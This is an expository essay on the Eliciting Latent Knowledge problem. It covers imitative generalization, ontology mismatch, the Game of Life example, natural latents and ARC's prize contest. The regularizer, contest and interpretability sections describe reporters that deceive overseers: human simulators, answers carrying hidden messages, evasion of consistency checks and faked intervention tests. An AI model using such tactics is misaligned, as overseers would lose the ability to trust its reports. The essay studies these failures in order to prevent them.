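Imitative generalization began as a way to control how AI systems handle unfamiliar cases. Suppose every husky in a labelled set of dog photographs is on snow, but some huskies in a second, unlabelled set are on grass. A network may learn that a lot of white in the lower half of the picture means "husky". That rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly but fails for huskies on grass. People would hardly consider this rule, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog, not the ground.

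Imitative generalization puts this human expectation to work. Let $D$ be the labelled photographs $x$ with their labels $y$, and let $z$ be a set of instructions for telling breeds apart. The search chooses

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big].$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how probable people find the instructions before they check them against the data. $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability people would give to label $y$ for photograph $x$ if they took the instructions as true. With 100 photographs and invented probabilities, three candidates compare like this:

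| Instructions $z$ | Human prior | Log prior | Probability given to each correct label | Log-probability of all 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big, fluffy and wolfish | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | 0.9 | −10.5 | −17.4 |
| Huskies are pictures with a white lower half | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 0.9 | −10.5 | −22.0 |
| Breeds are hard to tell apart, so guess | 1 in 10 | −2.3 | 0.5 | −69.3 | −71.6 |

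The rule about white pixels fits the labels as well as the description of the dog does, but it is not chosen because people find it less plausible. People find the advice to guess plausible, but it predicts the labels badly.

People then use the best-scoring instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network trained to imitate those labels handles the remaining photographs. The network only labels photographs from the same collection as its training sample, so the step from snow to grass depends on human judgement. People can't score every candidate $z$, so other networks learn to imitate their two kinds of judgement during the search.

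A $z$ that describes dog breeds might be a page of text, but one that describes the whole world would be enormous. Christiano considered texts trillions of words long, which a network would store and produce piece by piece. Debate or amplification would help people consult the relevant parts.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words, however long the description. For example, written instructions that let a blind person recognize huskies would have to explain how to find edges in the picture pixel by pixel. In another version of the scheme, $z$ is therefore a neural network with notes attached, such as "this neuron indicates dog ears". People judge whether the notes match the network's connections. If the part labelled "snow" can activate the part labelled "husky" without any input from ears or fur, the labels are probably wrong. This version needs much less text, but people now rely on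 a network that they can run without understanding how it works.

### Why the cost argument doesn't apply

In the SmartVault, the data are camera footage and $z$ is a change to the human Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for the best change, using as much computation as developers would have used to train the ordinary predictor. If that works, people who adopt the change learn what gradient descent would have learned, including the fact about transistors. An operator can then stage the transistor attack and label it correctly, so training can reject a reporter that uses only the concepts helpers could have taught. It no longer matters how hard the knowledge is to explain, because people can use it without anyone first working out an explanation.

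Finding a good $z$ could be much harder than training a network to predict the data directly, partly because gradient descent can't easily improve a long text. The networks that imitate human judgement also have to predict what people would conclude under many different assumptions, which is harder than predicting labels. Christiano regarded these as concrete machine learning problems that researchers had a fair chance of solving, and the 2021 report assumes that somebody has solved them.

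### When the best model contains no diamond

The scheme needs a $z$ that adds the physics of transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. In the worst case, the Bayes net that predicts best has no variables for diamonds or robbers. It might also have variables with those names but different meanings, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. People who adopt this model can predict the camera footage very well but can't use it to say whether the diamond is in the room. This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model represents the world in terms that do not match human concepts.

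The human prior in the formula should favor models that use familiar concepts, since people would find such a strange model improbable. But the prior counts only once, while the other term grows with every clip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strange model gives each clip a log-probability only 0.001 higher than the best familiar model does. Over a billion clips, the difference adds up to 1,000,000, which outweighs the prior even if people find the familiar model $e^{900{,}000}$ times more probable. Developers could give the prior more weight, but their model would then predict less well than the one a competitor would use.

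People might still learn to understand the model, because they would already have it and could study how it makes its predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that runs our universe, along with a way to turn its output into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program, but might need only a few years to find people and tables in it. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it.

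They don't accept "people would recognize it" as a solution, because it isn't a procedure. They want a description of how people would tell a correct match from an incorrect one for any model, even if carrying it out would take a team impractically long. Without that, people have a model that predicts well and some easy cases with known answers, but they can't rule out a human simulator. Finding the match is ontology identification, which ARC treats as the special case of ELK in which the model does inference in a probabilistic model of the world. A comment on *Notes on learning the prior*, a later discussion of the scheme, gives two remaining routes to safety, one of which is that "something like ELK works".

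Christiano and colleagues doubt that the mismatch between an AI's model and a human's will be as tidy as the textbook case, in which the AI thinks in atoms and people think in solid objects. An AI might instead forecast events from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about models whose workings don't form a higher or lower level of description at all. They cite the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognize some structures and computations but could make no sense of many others.

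### How ELK became a separate problem

Christiano came to imitative generalization from a different worry, that gradient descent might produce a capable agent with goals of its own. He hoped developers could learn what such an agent knows without creating it. In 2020 he thought the scheme might remove one of the largest conceptual obstacles left for debate and amplification. But if the agent's goal is simple in the agent's own terms, people who have its knowledge in those terms still can't tell whether its plans are dangerous.

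His view changed in 2021. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* discusses the plan of training a model on easy questions and hoping it will answer hard ones honestly. He had long avoided this plan because he feared the model would learn to say whatever scores well. He now thought imitative generalization would sometimes need neural networks to translate between a model's thinking and human language, which would bring back many of the naive plan's difficulties.

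Christiano had already identified one of these difficulties. A model that predicts human behaviour contains an account of how people answer questions, so imitating their answers requires only a pointer to that account. Answering honestly requires a set of rules for putting the model's knowledge into words. In his example, the world model is a trillion bits long, honest answering adds 10,000 bits, and imitation adds only 1,000. A training process that favours shorter descriptions would therefore produce the imitator.

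His proposed remedy was to learn both kinds of answer together and require them to agree on a set of reliable examples. Very few possible models of human behaviour would pass that test, so the rules for honest language would help to specify the humans in the world model, whose description could then be about 10,000 bits shorter. The total, including both kinds of answer, comes to a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the imitator alone. This removes the imitator's advantage, but favouring honesty takes a further step. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with Christiano, describes many problems with the proposal and patches for some of them.

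Christiano then found a case that this remedy didn't seem to cover, in which imitation is simpler even if the AI has no other reason to model people. He set it out in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The human considers possible histories of the world $s$, with probabilities $P$, and a function $O$ gives what the camera would show in each. The AI has its own histories $s'$, probabilities $P'$ and camera function $O'$. A map $c$ converts the AI's histories into human ones. Given a question $q$ and footage $\omega$, the two ways of answering are

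$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega))\big),$$

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

The first is the direct translator's answer and the second is the human simulator's. Training has to find $c$ to build the translator, whereas the simulator needs only $P$ and $O$.

Christiano expected the simulator to be shorter because people may have acquired their picture of the world by something like a search for simple models that predict well. If so, that picture is already about as short as it can be, and nothing similar keeps $c$ short. He wrote that the whole argument "feels kind of shaky" and that it would be worth checking against specific examples.

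### The Game of Life

The example that followed is John Conway's Game of Life, a toy universe consisting of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. These rules produce recognizable shapes such as the "glider", a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid.

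In Christiano and colleagues' version, the grid is the real world and the predictor uses its rules. It starts with possible complete histories of every cell, discards those that contradict the camera's observations, and forecasts from the rest. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They don't know about cells, and explain the changing counts in terms of objects. For example, an object of type D has size 5 and moves diagonally, and "Active" regions produce one on 2% of steps. People use "Active" and "Stable" as catch-all names for whatever they can't identify.

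Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain place contains a D at a certain time. The direct translator interprets a D as a glider. It looks for the glider's cells in each of the predictor's possible histories and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain them. The human simulator converts the histories into counts and computes what people would infer from those counts.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up of a week's work with Christiano, describes how a human simulator's answer can contradict the predictor's histories. In its example, people distinguish "still life", which doesn't change, from "soup", which churns unpredictably. A cleverly built soup could keep its number of live cells constant. The predictor's histories would show it churning, but a human simulator would report still life because the counts stay the same. If people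 relied on walls of still life to protect something, an attacker could replace part of a wall with this soup and they would believe the wall was intact.

Both reporters fit the training data, so which one training finds may depend on their length. The translator has to contain the exact cell pattern for each type of object, and its length therefore grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator has to contain the rules that people use. "Moves diagonally, and Active regions emit one on 2% of steps" hardly gets longer if a D turns out to be a machine of a million cells. Christiano and colleagues say only that this part grows more slowly than the patterns do. For illustration, suppose that there are five types of object with patterns of $n$ cells each, that the translator needs one bit per cell, and that the simulator needs $1{,}000 + 10\sqrt{n}$ bits:

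| Cells in each pattern ($n$) | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 bits | 1,050 bits | Direct translator |
| 100 | 500 bits | 1,100 bits | Direct translator |
| 10,000 | 50,000 bits | 2,000 bits | Human simulator |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 bits | 11,000 bits | Human simulator |

With these numbers, the order changes at about 230 cells. A preference for simplicity helps the honest reporter when human concepts are close to the predictor's, but works against it when each concept corresponds to a large, intricate arrangement of cells. The effect of penalizing computing time may change in the same way, because the translator has to check every cell in a pattern while people's inference uses only coarse counts. ARC then considered penalizing other features of a bad reporter.

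The claim that the translator grows in proportion to size assumes that the patterns have no shorter description. A machine of a million cells built from a few repeated parts could have a very short one, and then the translator might stay short too. The example shows that preferring simplicity can lead to the wrong reporter, but not how often it would. That is enough under ARC's worst-case standard, but deciding whether to worry about actual networks requires knowing how much their concepts differ from human ones.

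### Whether concepts line up

In 2021, ARC had no firm view on how likely a model's concepts are to differ from human ones, and gave no figure. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that language models mostly use the same concepts as humans, but worried that optimistic stories about how familiar AI thinking will be "may be lacking in imagination". ARC did say that ontology identification might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Those figures reflect doubt about how much harder ELK becomes for models that do their own learning or optimization, rather than the likelihood of a mismatch.

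The main argument for optimism is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that many kinds of mind in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites this as evidence, along with the many recognizable concepts that researchers have found inside neural networks. It then examines when one mind can be certain that its concept is present in another's model.

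Suppose two agents assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them by different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable accounts for the whole connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so once you know its value, knowing $X_1$ doesn't help you predict $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. A hidden variable is redundant if you can work out its value from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

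The temperature of a gas is an example. Two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so either one reveals it, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other. Any other model that explains the connection between the two portions must contain the information they share, which includes the temperature. An agent with a completely different theory of physics must therefore have variables from which the temperature could be calculated. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If one portion alone did not reveal the temperature, another agent could use the state of that portion as its hidden variable, and a translation would not be guaranteed.

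If "the diamond is in the room" is a natural latent, the predictor's variables determine whether it is true, however strange those variables are. That would rule out the case in which the best model contains nothing corresponding to the diamond, but it wouldn't make the translation short. In the Game of Life, a correct translation exists at every size, and training may still favor the human simulator.

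The conditions are also hard to meet when somebody tampers with sensors. If $X_1$ is the camera footage, it has to be possible to tell from the footage alone whether the diamond is there, and a perfect forgery makes that impossible. People could choose other observables, such as different parts of the diamond, but they and the predictor would have to agree on the probabilities of those observables. The theorem allows for approximation by limiting the average uncertainty that remains. But a rare kind of forgery adds very little to an average, so an approximate translation could be wrong in exactly the cases that matter to the vault's owner. Wentworth and Lorell also note that natural latents don't always exist.

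Experiments on trained networks give some support to the idea of shared concepts, but less than they first seemed to. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: as networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a common model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, researchers give two networks the same items, or matching pictures and captions. Each network turns an item into a long list of numbers, and researchers measure how closely the similarities between items in one network match those in the other.

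*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on such similarity tests by chance. On a common measure of overall similarity, two unrelated networks score roughly the length of the lists of numbers they use to represent items, divided by the number of items. With lists of 100 numbers and 1,000 items, the score is about 0.1, and it rises for wider networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With two 12-layer networks there are 144 chances of a lucky match, and with two 48-layer networks there are 2,304.

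To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the pairs no longer matched, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items that one network placed close together still tended to be close together in the other, but the distances between them did not match.

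Researchers are still working out how to interpret this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they cover nearby items or the whole arrangement, so the result needn't mean that only local structure converges. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies reach different conclusions because they use different criteria for calling two representations aligned. Their experiments covered dozens of vision and language models. They also conclude that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet, so convergence may depend on how developers train a model as well as on how capable it is.

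These results make a total mismatch less likely, since networks trained on quite different data agree on which things are alike. But they compare networks with each other, whereas ELK involves a network and a human. If brains share the common representation, the hypothesis predicts that larger models, models trained on more kinds of task, and models that handle both images and text will match brain recordings better (*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 2025). Another limitation is that most work on convergence concerns models of still images and text, while the SmartVault's predictor forecasts the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models of that kind as largely unexplored.

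Average similarity is also a poor guide to the cases ELK is about. A person would place a clip of a real diamond close to a clip of a perfect forgery because they look the same, but a predictor that detects the forgery may place them far apart. If only 10 clips in 1,010 are forgeries, the person and the predictor could arrange nearly all the others identically and get an excellent score. That score would be almost no evidence about whether anyone could read the difference between real and forged diamonds from the predictor's internal state.

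## Trained reporters, interpretability and the choice between rival readings

A reporter is a way of reading the predictor's internal state, and many readings fit the labelled clips. Suppose the predictor's state is different on each of the 1,010 clips in the SmartVault example. A reading then only has to assign "yes" or "no" to each of 1,010 states. The training clips fix 1,000 of those answers and leave the other 10 open, so $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ readings match every label. The direct translator and the human simulator are two of them. Each of the other 1,022 agrees with the direct translator on some of the later clips and with the human simulator on the rest.

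Anyone who wants to read a model's knowledge therefore needs some reason to prefer one reading besides its agreement with the labels. Christiano and colleagues tried to supply one with a regularizer, a penalty that training adds to the reporter's score. If $L(r)$ is the loss of reporter $r$ on the labelled questions, $R(r)$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength, training minimizes

$$L(r) + \lambda R(r).$$

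When the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same $L$, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss, however small $\lambda$ is. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties, each meant to penalize something the human simulator must do but the direct translator need not. They found a counterexample to each, though some counterexamples are much weaker than others.

### Complexity and computing time

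Penalizing complexity might favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's state, while the simulator has to contain the whole human picture of the world and a method for drawing conclusions from it. Developers could widen this difference by training a reporter to answer just one question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. The translator would then need only one or two concepts, but the simulator would still need most of the human picture. Reliable answers to even one question would be useful, because developers could train a general reporter to agree with them.

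The Game of Life example has already shown how this fails when the predictor's concepts are far from human ones. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a series of predictors that work with rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. "A person in the room" takes longer to define at each stage, and eventually its definition could be longer than the entire human model of the world. They admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex. But they think translating existing networks' concepts into human ones may already be complicated.

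A penalty on computing time looks vulnerable to the same objection. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, a translator that performs one trivial operation on each needs ten trillion operations per answer, and the simulator may need far fewer. However, the simulator has to work out what happened from the footage, and many problems of this kind are very hard. The translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, and the computation this saves may grow as the predictor does.

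The counterexample is that the training questions may not be hard enough for the difference in computation to matter. Harder questions don't automatically help, because neither reporter could decrypt an encrypted message. Developers would need questions that take a lot of computation to answer from the footage with human concepts, but that the predictor has already answered for its own purposes. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might build a data set with enough such questions, and wrote that this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than the earlier ones.

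### The robber who tampers first

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. An honest reporter shouldn't need it, since the predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing reliance on late ("downstream") variables. The reporter may read any of the predictor's variables, but the penalty counts all the computation that went into them. It also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the predictor's computation itself.

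Suppose the predictor simulates each episode in ten steps and finishes the video at the tenth. In one training episode, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has simulated the theft. The human simulator needs the rest of the video to predict whether people will notice anything.

A third reporter works like the honest one, except that it also answers "yes" as soon as it can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe. The table shows each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" and the step at which it can answer.

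| Episode (invented steps) | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Honest reporter with the extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: theft behind a screen at step 4, screen rips at step 9 | No, step 4 | No, step 10 | No, step 4 |
| Training: robber makes the camera always show a diamond at step 3, gives up at step 7 | Yes, step 7 | Yes, step 10 | Yes, step 3 |
| Later: robber makes the camera always show a diamond at step 3, steals it at step 7 | No, step 7 | Yes, step 10 | Yes, step 3 |

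All three reporters answer both training questions correctly. The honest reporter waits 5.5 steps on average, the human simulator 10, and the reporter with the extra rule 3.5. The penalty rules out the plain human simulator, but it selects the reporter with the extra rule, which is still a bad one. When the robber tampers first and steals later, it is clear at step 3 that nobody would ever see a theft, but not yet that one will happen. The selected reporter stops there and says the diamond is safe.

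A reporter could plausibly learn such a rule because each further step of a huge predictor takes a lot of computation, so even a small chance of skipping the rest justifies a long search for a reason to stop. The vault's search for highly rated plans could also lead to this kind of early tampering.

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator is specific to its predictor, like a dictionary for one language. To tell whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and the same check would give meaningless answers in a predictor with different variables. The human simulator reads only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

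This is more reasonable than it sounds. If you already know the human picture of the world, you can learn a lot about the predictor from a translator between the two, so the same bits can help to describe both the predictor and the translator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe, the translator 6,000 and the simulator 2,000. Counted separately, the predictor and translator need 16,000 bits and the predictor and simulator 12,000. But if the translator saves 5,000 bits of the predictor's description, the first total drops to 11,000 and the translator is preferred.

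A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorizing its intended predictor. Before each answer, it checks a few of the predictor's variables at random. If they match what it memorized, it answers as a human would, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score, and the checks take almost no time.

Memorizing takes bits, so the penalty still helps when the predictor is complicated. But if the predictor takes only 1,000 bits, the translator can save at most 1,000, and the simulator still wins with a total of 3,000 against at least 6,000. A predictor can be enormous and still have a short description, as in a simulation of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Christiano and colleagues note a weakness in this counterexample of theirs, since a good predictor must also encode which starting conditions are likely, and that includes everything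 it knows about human psychology. They doubt that this makes the penalty work but consider the matter unsettled.

### Answers that have to fit together

The remaining penalty compares a reporter's answers on different inputs. If two episodes are almost identical but tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there may be reporting what people can see.

Some inconsistencies show up only in statistics. In ARC's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents the theft. The vault succeeds 1% of the time, and in another 1% of cases it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences have an innocent-looking feature that helps to corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory. When that feature is present, the predictor assigns tampering a 49% probability. People can see the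 feature but don't know what it does, so they would still put the probability of tampering at 1%.

With the feature present, the diamond looks safe about half the time. People consider two explanations for this equally likely, tampering and a successful defence, so the human simulator reports each in about 25% of cases. It almost never reports both, because either is enough to explain the footage. If the two events were unrelated, it would report both in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, with no such connection between them. An auditor who looked at thousands of answers could notice that the simulator reports the two events together less often than chance would predict, even though there is no physical reason for this.

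If developers choose the comparisons at random, a bad reporter has no information about which other answers it has to match. Detectives use the same method when they question two suspects in separate rooms. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning several provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. Christiano and colleagues hoped that honesty might be the way to stay consistent across so many possible comparisons that takes the least computation.

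Their counterexample is a reporter that anticipates the checks. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for events whose statistics would seem suspicious, and adjusts its answers to hide the pattern. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about how people are wrong about the memory feature, and getting that seems to require running the huge predictor many times. But the reporter might find the same mistake by running a model only twice the size of the human one. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, running this smaller model repeatedly takes very little compute by comparison. Christiano and colleagues describe this reply as "very far from watertight".

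ARC was more hopeful than the five failures would suggest. It had first thought that the core problem was finding any loss that is lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator, and several of the penalties seem to achieve this in the simplest case. The reporter that defeats the downstream penalty contains an honest translator along with a harmful shortcut. ARC hoped to use imitative generalization to learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate pieces that people could apply, and then to drop the shortcuts. It gave less than a 50% chance that anyone could improve the penalties enough to force bad reporters into this form.

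Christiano and colleagues also wrote that if they had to use a powerful model without a solution, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases probably does so by imitating people, so it is unlikely to raise an alarm that people wouldn't raise. This reasoning no longer holds if developers reward reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another.

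### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered the public $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. A strategy could win without solving ELK if the breaker would have to assume something new to defeat it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals over the whole contest, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC was surprised by how often different people had arrived at the same idea.

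The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. It grew out of the simpler idea of rewarding varied answers, since the direct translator's answers distinguish a real diamond from a perfect forgery and the human simulator's don't. But the human simulator can produce variety by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and describing a random scene that fits the footage. Because random answers aren't useful, entrants suggested training a second AI to use the reporter's answers for a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did well.

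A reporter could cheat by hiding messages in its wording, and ARC gave only honourable mentions to entries with that weakness. Better entries restricted the reporter to short answers and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat those, ARC had to assume that the reporter could encode information in its answers about facts that the footage leaves open. In an extreme case, it could use answers about events on the far side of the moon, which have no bearing on anything people can check. Developers could avoid questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many facts about the vault just as open, including whether somebody tampered with the camera. The reporter may therefore choose its answer about tampering to fit the hidden message.

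Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that similar situations should get similar answers. In one example, a series of robbers each raise a screen showing a fake diamond in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery and half as long in each later one. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth robberies in almost the same way. The human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine but says the diamond never moved in the tenth, even though the speed changed only slightly. A penalty on sudden jumps between answers would count against the human simulator.

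Defining which situations are similar is difficult. The natural measure is how close the predictor's internal states are, but a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" hardly changes the text but reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then have to change suddenly between close internal states, and a human simulator's answers might do so less often. ARC didn't find a definition of similarity that avoids this problem.

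These counterexamples are less persuasive than the original one. The original needs hardly any assumptions to show that the two reporters do equally well on labelled clips, whereas the encoded answers require facts that none of the developers' checks constrain and a way to exploit them with little computation. The contest produced more penalties that would probably hinder a bad reporter, but under ARC's rules a strategy that works in most cases still counts as a failure.

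### Whether interpretability escapes the problem

Interpretability researchers look for a model's knowledge directly instead of training a reporter to state it. In the easy case, where a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is there, researchers can go through the neurons by hand, and developers can train a reporter with a penalty for reading many neurons. They might still pick a neuron that tracks whether people will think the diamond is there, but its connections to other neurons could expose the mistake.

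In the cases that worry ARC, the diamond corresponds to a complicated function of many neurons, so researchers need a long recipe to turn the network's state into a statement about the diamond. A long recipe can create the structure they are looking for. The human simulator is one such recipe. Someone who found it and tested it on the 1,000 labelled clips could claim to have located the network's representation of the diamond, even though the recipe does not use whatever the network has computed about the diamond. The danger is greatest when the recipe is more complex than the network, because it can then build the concept from scratch.

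To reject such a recipe, the researcher needs standards, such as whether this reading of one part of the network fits their readings of the other parts, or whether the recipe does too much of the computation itself. Christiano and colleagues observe that these standards amount to the consistency checks and penalties they had tried on trained reporters. If researchers could state them exactly, developers could use them as a loss to train a reporter or as instructions for automated interpretability. If they can't, everyone has to hope that the researchers' judgement will carry over to more capable models.

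This is a good argument that both approaches need a rule for choosing between readings, but it doesn't show that they have equally good evidence to base the rule on. A defender of interpretability can reply that it gives researchers evidence they can't get from a reporter's answers.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain pattern of activity in the network means "the diamond is gone". They can test this using information that the labels don't contain. One test is to write the pattern into the network while it is predicting an ordinary clip. If the researcher is right, the predicted video should now show an empty pedestal, unless the network also represents a tampered camera, in which case the video should still show a diamond. A pattern that meant "people will see no diamond", and that the network computed from the finished video, would have no effect on the video. The researcher can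 also trace how the network produced the pattern. If it depends on the state of the lock and the robber's route through the building, it is much more likely to be about the diamond than about what people will see.

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that builds such a test into training. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to answer some question differently. They then rerun the later part of the computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers make sense given the new one. For example, if the reporter now says that the diamond has left the room, it should no longer say that the robber's bag is empty.

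The Alignment Research Center replied by describing a reporter that fakes the experiment's result. This reporter treats one part of the predictor's state as a signal and simulates a human while the signal looks normal. If the signal has been altered, the reporter interprets the alteration as an instruction, such as "suppose the diamond had left", and answers as a human would under that supposition. Altering the signal is a smaller change than altering everything that would really differ if the diamond were gone, so the test selects that change, and the reporter's answers always make sense.

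This counterexample is weaker against interpretability than against Demski's proposal. The reporter has a fake signal only because training rewarded it for passing the test. A researcher who experiments on a finished predictor creates no such incentive, so a reading that survives several unrelated interventions deserves a good deal of trust. But this advantage shrinks as researchers automate their work. A program that generates millions of candidate readings and keeps those that pass the causal tests selects for the ability to pass, just as training does.

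ARC also had a simpler objection, which doesn't depend on cheating. A predictor might keep a running list of claims in an internal language, and where it stores the claim about the diamond might depend on which claims came before it. The researcher would then have no fixed pattern to edit. Experiments with probes, which are simple models trained to read a network's internal state, could partly answer whether real networks work this way. In 2021, ARC was most excited about a related idea, judging a reporter by why its answers are consistent. That idea led to ARC's later work on heuristic explanations.

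### Interpretations that make every answer true

A more general version of this worry arises in logic, where an interpretation of a language assigns a thing to each name and a relation to each verb or preposition. A sentence is true under an interpretation if the assigned things stand in the assigned relation. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and relations, is true under some interpretation, which logicians can build out of whole numbers. Being true under some interpretation therefore shows only that a set of sentences is consistent.

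A reporter can be seen as an interpretation of human sentences in terms of the predictor's state, and training adjusts it until the labellers' answers are true under that interpretation. In the intended interpretation of "The diamond is on the pedestal", "diamond" refers to whatever in the predictor's state represents the diamond. In a rival one, "diamond" refers to the part that represents the diamond's image in the video, "pedestal" refers to the pedestal's image, and "on" means "directly above in the picture". Both interpretations make every label true as long as the camera works. If somebody tampers with the camera to hide the diamond's theft, the sentence is false under the intended interpretation but true under the rival one.

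Guaranteeing that the reporter never misstates what its own dictionary implies wouldn't be enough, because a reporter with the picture dictionary meets that condition. In a more extreme case, a reporter could work out what answers the labellers would give and then construct a dictionary that makes those answers true.

Gödel's theorem guarantees only that an interpretation exists, and training might never find it. Most interpretations are absurdly long, and more labels would rule out many of the rest, because few things have exactly the same structure as something else. The picture dictionary is worrying because it is short, which an existence theorem doesn't establish. The logical argument shows that we can't rely on agreement with the labels alone, but it doesn't show that a sensible preference among dictionaries would fail.

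One possible remedy is to learn the dictionary of the predictor's concepts while the predictor is still simple. Interpretability experts could read the network early in training, note each concept as it appears, and follow it as the network grows. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for a similar proposal, which trains a sequence of reporters for more and more capable predictors. An honest reporter for a simple predictor may be easy to find, and each later reporter should need only a small correction to the one before it.

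ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new method of prediction. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracks individual cells might begin to track gliders as well. It might give the new method very little weight at first, so its predictions would change smoothly. But the honest reporter would immediately need a complete translation of the new method into human terms, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be shorter. Close tracking would help if a network's concepts mostly develop gradually, and ARC's argument gives no reason to think they don't.

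### What the 2026 impossibility theorem proves

An accurate dictionary would reveal what the predictor believes, and the predictor may be wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the difference exactly. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. One diagram describes the real world and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, describes the agent's beliefs. An answer $y$ to a question about variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y = y$ in the real world. It is honest if $y$ is the agent's best guess given its observations $o$, so that for every other value $\hat{y}$

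$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o).$$

If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and believes them when they wrongly call a player offside, the referee's decision is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to identify the answer. Rewarding true answers is therefore a sensible way to seek honest ones, if somebody can tell which answers are true.

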